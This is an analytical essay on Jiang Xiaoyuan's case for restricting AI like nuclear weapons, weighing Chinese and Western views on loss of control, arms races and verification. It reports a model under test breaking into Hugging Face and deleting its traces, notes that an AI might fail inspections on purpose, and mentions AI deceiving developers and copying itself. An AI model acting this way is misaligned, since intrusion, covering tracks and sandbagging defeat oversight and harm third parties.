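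Whether AI could make the rapid final step Jiang expects depends on how fast the gains from each generation shrink. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, on some agreed scale, then after 50 generations the AI is about 117 times as capable as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. A rapid final step would require something like the first case.

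Fang Shimin (2026), a Chinese science writer, rejects most of the threat thesis but takes self-improvement seriously. In *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How great are the dangers of AI?") he attributes fears of extinction by superintelligence to too much science fiction and says that present AI is not really intelligent. Yet he thinks a disastrous loss of control is possible and becoming more likely, because AI can now write its own code. Companies want models that improve on their own, he writes, but for now people still have to supply the judgment. His two positions are in tension, because a program that can rewrite itself and escape control has much of what people mean by a dangerous intelligence.

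In June 2026, Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, described AI's evolution of itself as "feasible but not controllable" (可行但不可控). According to 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), he thinks AI has not developed consciousness in the narrow human sense but already reacts in ways that look conscious. He warns against exaggerating the danger. He says AI and humans may be able to coexist rationally because AI needs electricity and humans need food.

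That is weak support for optimism, because different needs can still lead to conflict over the same resources. People need electricity too, and power stations and data centres take up land that could grow food.

Huang is more confident about robots. He says that their makers will keep them within rules, can monitor everything they perceive and intend to do, and can step in before they act. If he is right, people can control a robot that stays as its makers built it, but it is unclear how long the monitoring would work on a system that could redesign itself. Pachocki, by contrast, admits that no laboratory has really solved the problem of monitoring advanced AI or keeping its aims in line with human ones.

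Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, holds a view closer to Jiang's. According to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), he said at the World Peace Forum in July 2026 that there had always been a risk that AI would replace humans and cause their extinction, and that people must not forget their responsibility to control it.

### Harm without a revolt

Even under Huang's peaceful coexistence, an AI that obeyed every order might do so much for people that their lives lost all purpose. The reporter who interviewed Jiang in 2015 listed a loss of meaning among the worries about AI. Jiang came close to making that argument twice in the July 2017 debate, but did not make it.

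The first time, a manager from a solar panel factory in Hangzhou described how robot arms had helped cut a workshop from over 300 people to 80. Jiang said the danger was unemployment, "or the loss of human worth", but he did not develop the point about worth. He said people without work might enjoy themselves or create things, but they would also have unlimited time to build up resentment. His concern was social stability, so this belongs with his argument about jobs.

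He then turned to the idea that people could merge with machines and become like gods. He argued that a person's sense of identity rests on memory, and that if engineers could implant memories, people might no longer know who they were and others could control their thoughts. He said merging might be just a gentle way of eliminating humanity. This argument doesn't depend on AI being superintelligent or hostile. But someone would have to write the memories, so the threat might come from a government or a company as easily as from AI. Not every implant would have this effect either, since a device that restored movement to a paralysed person would not change their memories.

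### AI misbehaviour in 2026

Jiang had no example in 2017 of an AI escaping human control, but Fang describes one from the summer of 2026. A model under test inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and deleted the traces of the break-in. OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told them.

The break-in does not amount to a revolt, which would require the model to have goals of its own. It shows that the model did something its makers had not approved, but not why. The model may have been pursuing a task its testers had set, much as the program in the boat race pursued points.

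Deleting the traces looks more like something Jiang's scheming machine would do. But hackers routinely delete their traces, so a model trained to hack might do the same without planning to deceive its makers.

But the case supports his worry about control. The model did harm outside the company testing it, and the company did not notice. Yuan Wei's view that the risks of AI come from the way society uses it explains only part of what happened, because OpenAI chose to build and test the model but did not choose to attack Hugging Face.

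Hugging Face's chief executive was unimpressed by the wider alarm, and compared AI companies warning about AI to an air-conditioner salesman talking about global warming. These companies may have a motive to exaggerate the danger, but their warnings could still be right.

Even if people can respond to such warnings, they may not. Wang doubted in 2020 that the existing ways of governing AI could contain it. He found over 70 sets of ethical rules, but most had few details and no penalties. Companies had weak incentives to restrain themselves. Google gave up Project Maven, an AI project for the American military, after its employees protested, but Amazon and Microsoft kept seeking military customers. Joseph Redmon, who invented a widely used method of image recognition, left the field over its military uses and its threat to privacy, but Wang expected very few scientists to follow him.

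## Restricting AI as nuclear weapons are restricted

In the 2017 article, Jiang calls on countries to restrict AI internationally as they restrict nuclear weapons. He wants the restrictions to cover AI in general, not only AI weapons, and he does not rely on scientists or companies to restrain themselves.

Governments have restricted nuclear weapons in several ways, though, and each would affect AI differently. The United States and Russia capped their long-range missiles, and a similar cap on AI would let the leading countries keep their best systems. Most countries promised never to build a bomb, but the same promise for AI would bind only newcomers. Many countries also signed a ban on nuclear tests, and an AI version might stop companies from training large new models. Jiang's wish to stop some technologies at the source is more ambitious than any of these, because governments made all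 the nuclear rules after the bomb existed.

### Acting while the tiger is small

People often call science a double-edged sword. At the 2017 roundtable, Jiang said that AI was making the two edges increasingly unequal as the harmful one grew. He was responding to Lin's estimate of a 50% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. His point is reasonable for a danger that large, since extinction would also end every benefit AI had brought.

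Jiang did not measure either the benefits or the harms of ordinary AI. Wei had told the same audience that face recognition at the 2010 Shanghai Expo compared nearly a million faces a day, and gave this as an example of Chinese success. Such a system can also track people through a city. In this case the same ability produces both the benefit and the harm, and it is hard to say which grows faster.

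Liu Yidong, a scholar of technological risk, writes more broadly about "ruin-causing knowledge" (致毁知识) in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* (2020), and argues that all existing defences against technological disaster have serious gaps. This offers one reason to expect technology's harms to grow, because nobody can withdraw the knowledge of how to make a dangerous product, even if a company withdraws the product itself.

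Jiang's tiger analogy supports acting early, because a cub is easier to cage than an adult. Wei replied that researchers focus on the technical challenge while the risks are small or controllable, but this describes the habit Jiang was complaining about without defending it. Wei could have argued that nobody knows early on which danger to guard against. Liang Zheng, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua, made that point to Wenhui Bao in May 2023. He called it the Collingridge dilemma: regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it appears, and once it has appeared, acting is often too late or too expensive.

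Liang was fairly optimistic, because people have escaped this dilemma many times by adding safeguards. Carmakers fitted brakes before cars sold widely, and they were still adding safety features such as airbags more than a century after the car's invention. But engineers can improve cars after a crash kills a few people. If Jiang is right about the worst case, there would be no chance to improve AI afterward. Liang admitted that AI was moving much faster than earlier technologies.

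Wang Qian and Zhang Wei propose a compromise in which people assess a technology before developing it, govern it as it changes and stop at intervals to reconsider. In Jiang's terms, the owners could keep the tiger for another year if it still seemed safe, but this approach only works if somebody has the power to take it away from them.

Lin instead objected that the people who use science cause the harm, not the scientists, and that fearing science would do nothing for the nation's survival. Yuan Wei similarly claims that AI's risks come from its application. But even if users deserve the blame, it may be easier to control the makers, because a few laboratories build the most capable AI and huge numbers of people use it. Governments already control nuclear weapons this way, by monitoring the plants that make the nuclear material as well as the people who might fire the missiles.

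Lin also pointed out that brain scientists kill animals in their research. He supposed Jiang would have to call this evil, although the knowledge gained can help patients with brain disease. The example shows that some harmful research is worth doing, but Jiang could accept that and still object to research that might kill everyone.

### If China stops, others will not

Lin's most effective reply was that a country which restrains itself only falls behind those that do not. If China stopped developing AI, he said, American and British scientists would go on even faster, and China would be "backward and beaten" (落后挨打) again, as it was a century ago, or another country would destroy it. The phrase is a common Chinese summary of the foreign invasions that followed the Opium Wars.

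The panel had already been discussing AI as a contest. Wei put China slightly behind the United States and well ahead of everyone else. Lin thought China was good at following but short of original research, and he wanted it to lead the next wave. He recommended the example of DARPA, the American military research agency. DARPA began funding work on brain-like computers in 2008, and by 2014 IBM had produced a chip through that work.

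Jiang conceded that if China did not develop AI, others would. This is a very strong objection to one country stopping alone. If other countries build a dangerous AI anyway, China faces the danger whether or not it takes part. Staying out would not lower Lin's 50% risk, and it would make China weaker.

But Jiang calls for an international restriction, so countries would stop together. Lin's objection then applies only if some of them would cheat, and cheating matters less the sooner the others would notice it. Suppose a forbidden system takes a year to build. If inspectors find it after three months, the other countries have nine months to threaten sanctions or restart their own work, but they have only one month if inspectors find it after eleven.

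### Einstein's letter

Jiang illustrated his concession with the example of Albert Einstein. According to Wenhui Bao's transcript, he said that Einstein promoted the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atom bomb, by writing to President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany was studying the bomb and would threaten the free world. Jiang said that Einstein signed a declaration late in life demanding a ban on nuclear weapons, because he recognised that the work was evil in itself and that he had done it only out of necessity.

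This is roughly right about the letter of August 1939, which the physicist Leo Szilard largely drafted and Einstein signed. Einstein told Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and urged him to secure a supply of ore and speed up research. He noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments, but he did not state that Germany was building a bomb. The Manhattan Project began three years later, and Einstein never worked on it.

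Jiang's account of the 1955 manifesto is less accurate. The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted it, and Einstein signed it days before he died. Its signatories thought an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons would be useful, but they mainly wanted governments to give up war. They warned that once a war began, countries would ignore any peacetime promise not to use hydrogen bombs and would start making them again. This warning weakens Jiang's use of the manifesto to support restricting a weapon by treaty.

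The history also weakens the race objection. Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling in 1954 that signing the letter had been a great mistake, though he offered the excuse that the Germans might have built the bomb. Germany never came close to building one, and the Americans kept working on theirs after Germany surrendered. A government that builds AI because it believes its rivals are about to could be making the same error.

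### Building first and restricting later

Jiang concluded that if China developed military AI, it should do so in the spirit of Two Bombs, One Satellite (两弹一星), its Cold War programme to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite.

This can be compatible with his call for restraint. On the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and proposed a world summit to ban them. It has maintained ever since that its weapons are defensive (Niu 2025, *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security*). Two Chinese security scholars, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (no known connection to Jiang Xiaoyuan), recommend a similar combination for military AI. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025), they argue that China should greatly strengthen its ability to fight with AI while promoting global AI rules and seeking common ground with the United States.

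A country can hold both positions without hypocrisy, but the ban China proposed in 1964 never came. An earlier American attempt had also failed. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed that the UN control nuclear resources. *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, calls the offer unprecedented and noble. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the Americans to give up theirs before it accepted inspections. It tested its own in 1949. Countries that are ahead tend to want rules that preserve their lead, while those behind want to catch up before they sign.

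Jiang's own comparison of AI to a tiger raises a further difficulty. Governments can build nuclear weapons first and negotiate afterwards because the weapons can sit in silos for decades, but the tiger is supposed to be dangerous even if nobody orders it to attack. A government could build software that recognises tanks and give it up later, but the tiger comparison warns against taking that approach with a strong AI that might escape control. Jiang's two positions are consistent if China builds the military systems it cannot avoid and joins other countries in not building AI that nobody could control, but he did not make that distinction at the roundtable.

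### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty works

The main international restriction on nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It let the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, but required them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All the others promised not to acquire any. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody was diverting material from reactors to bombs.

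The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than many people expected. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though dozens could probably have built them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. China at first denounced the treaty as a way for the two superpowers to keep their monopoly, and joined only in 1992.

China is a recognised nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty only because it tested a bomb before the treaty's cutoff date. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy", 2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University warn that if governments expect a similar treaty for AI, they will hurry to develop the technology before the rules shut out latecomers. The spirit of Two Bombs, One Satellite would encourage such a rush.

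### Uranium, chips and algorithms

Su and Jia do not name Jiang, but they answer his kind of comparison in detail. One difference they point out is that a bomb needs scarce uranium or plutonium and large plants that are easy to monitor, while AI needs algorithms, data and computing power, which spread much more easily.

Advanced computer chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium. Only a few companies can make them, and Su and Jia accept that computing power became a bottleneck once large language models arrived. But physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs (the IAEA treats about eight kilograms as enough), while the computing needed for a given AI falls as algorithms improve. If it halved every year, a system that took 32,000 chips today would take 1,000 in five years, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its limit and would cover more ordinary computers each time. A finished AI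 model is also a file, which a thief can copy without taking the original.

Su and Jia argue that such controls fail, citing the American restrictions on chip exports and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because Jiang wants an agreement that the rival would join, whereas the United States was trying to hold its rival back and so gave it every reason to get around the controls.

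Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, thinks compliance would be harder to check for AI than for nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he points out that inspectors can count missiles and warheads but would struggle to count algorithms, let alone discover everything an algorithm can do. They could find large data centres by their buildings and electricity use, and could count the chips inside. But they could not tell from outside whether the chips were training a system for medicine or for cyberattacks. Inspectors might also test a forbidden system and pass it as harmless, because, as Jiang suggests, an AI might fail a test on purpose.

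Private companies also complicate efforts to restrict AI. Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes, but in the United States competing companies lead AI development, so Sullivan wants more people involved in the talks. The companies can also disagree with their own government. In March 2026, Yang Ran reported in *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理* that the American company Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government told its agencies to phase out the company's products. Still, private ownership doesn't rule out Jiang's proposal, since governments license and inspect private firms in many industries.

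AI's civilian value is a more serious objection. Most countries lost little by giving up nuclear weapons, and the treaty let them keep nuclear power. The IAEA has long experience of checking that civilian nuclear programs aren't used to make weapons. But Sullivan notes that the same AI model that helps scientists may also help someone kill people. Su and Jia compare AI to solar power, which can spread widely without a central authority, and warn that nuclear-style secrecy would slow research and widen the gap between rich and poor countries. This is a strong argument against restricting AI in general, but a much weaker one against restricting only the few most capable systems, which is a narrower proposal than Jiang's.

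The last difference is that AI might do great harm without anyone intending it. Nuclear deterrence works because leaders fear retaliation, but the threat of retaliation can't deter a malfunctioning program. Su and Jia add that nuclear regulators know what the danger is but not always where it is, while nobody can be sure of either with AI. Governments took nuclear cooperation seriously after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Su and Jia observe that AI has had no comparable scare.

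Yet this difference could also make agreement easier. A country that gives up its nuclear weapons loses something useful to it. An AI that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it as much as anyone else, so a government that believed this would have a selfish reason not to build one. Agreement therefore depends largely on whether governments believe it, and experts still dispute whether superintelligence is possible.

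Su and Jia would rather compare AI to the internet, electricity or even food safety. These comparisons suit everyday uses of AI better and are less likely to cause panic. But when contaminated food makes people ill, officials can withdraw it and tighten the rules. The dispute is about whether people could recover from the worst failure of AI, and comparing AI to food assumes that they could.

### A law against machine consciousness

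Wei offered a more modest alternative to a nuclear-style restriction, saying that the laws on cloning had set a good example and that AI might need a similar law. He said research on brain-inspired computing could imitate calculation, reasoning and memory, but scientists might have to slow or stop it once it reached human consciousness.

Such a law would affect almost no useful AI. But the cloning example is less helpful than it looks. Cloning a person gives a country no military advantage, so the race objection hardly applies, whereas Lin expected countries to spend heavily on conscious robots. Comparing genes can also show that a child is a clone, but no accepted test shows that a machine is conscious.

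Even a perfectly enforced ban would miss much of the danger, since an AI can do harm without being conscious. A law could instead forbid particular abilities or actions. Scientists from China and the West proposed similar red lines in Beijing in 2024, including one against AI copying or improving itself without human approval. Inspectors could at least look for such behavior, although an AI might hide it.

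Answering the question about Harari, the sociologist Yu raised the possibility that humans might give machines a "heart". According to Wenhui Bao's report of the questions, he said that nobody could yet predict whether this was technically possible, but that he believed future humans would not let their own creation end them. The race objection is a reason to doubt this, because each country might want to avoid the danger and still go ahead for fear of the others.

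### Chinese calls for restraint since 2023

The AI safety researcher Zeng Yi is the best-known Chinese advocate of slowing AI development. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a pause of at least six months on AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He told Wenhui Bao that companies were rushing to build large models and that few said how they would prevent the risks. He thought six months was too short to deal with the dangers but much better than making no preparations.

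By February 2026 Zeng was discussing superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) contains excerpts from his interview with a commentator for People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. He says it is better to slow down and lay a foundation for safety than to risk an irreversible disaster. He warns against an arms race and wants an effective international institution to coordinate AI governance. Engineers now teach AI human values mostly by having people rate its answers, and he expects this to fail with superintelligence.

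Zeng agrees with Jiang about the danger and the need for international action. But he hopes that a superintelligence could develop empathy and moral intuition of its own, and he describes safety as something to build into it, whereas Jiang's tiger argument is about whether to raise the animal at all. Zeng does not explain how to check whether the machine's empathy was real.

Other leading scientists have asked for control rather than prohibition. According to Huanqiu, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao (姚期智) joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in signing a statement in Shanghai in 2025. They called on governments and researchers to keep advanced AI under human control and aligned with human aims, and cited evidence that existing systems had deceived their developers.

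Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that so many warnings have led to so little cooperation because countries now compete to define the risk. Americans emphasise threats to human existence from the most advanced models, which makes American companies indispensable to any solution. Europeans emphasise ethics, where they have experience as regulators. China presents AI safety as a global public good that a few countries should not monopolise. Dong therefore rejects a single global agreement and wants different systems of governance to compete and learn from one another.

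This plausibly explains why conferences achieve so little, but a danger can be real even if a government has a selfish reason to emphasise it. Dong's remedy also suits some risks better than others. Countries can try different rules on biased hiring software and copy whichever works best. But if one country's experiment released an unstoppable AI, the others would not get the chance to learn from it.

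Chinese officials now speak publicly of the risk of losing control of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, collected their statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, said that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

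MIRI had a reason to choose the most encouraging passages, but even these fall short of Jiang's proposal. The officials want international rules, mostly through the UN, but none of them offers to stop building advanced AI. The statements also do not mention Jiang, so they are not evidence that he influenced policy.

China has also begun to treat AI as a matter for arms control. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control has a chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI. This was the first time China had given these fields their own chapter, according to Jiang Tianjiao (2026) in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*.

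Actual agreements are narrow. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan recalls that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate, although hardly any reasonable person would argue the opposite. The later Geneva agreement on autonomous weapons may lead only to non-binding rules. In *'Machine warfare is coming'*, Carol Yang reports that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, thought a major convention on military AI unlikely in the short term.

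The nuclear system that Jiang Xiaoyuan took as his model is in trouble. Jiang Tianjiao argues in *What is nuclear order?* (2026) that the order the United States and the Soviet Union built during the Cold War has irreversibly ended, and that no new order has yet replaced it.
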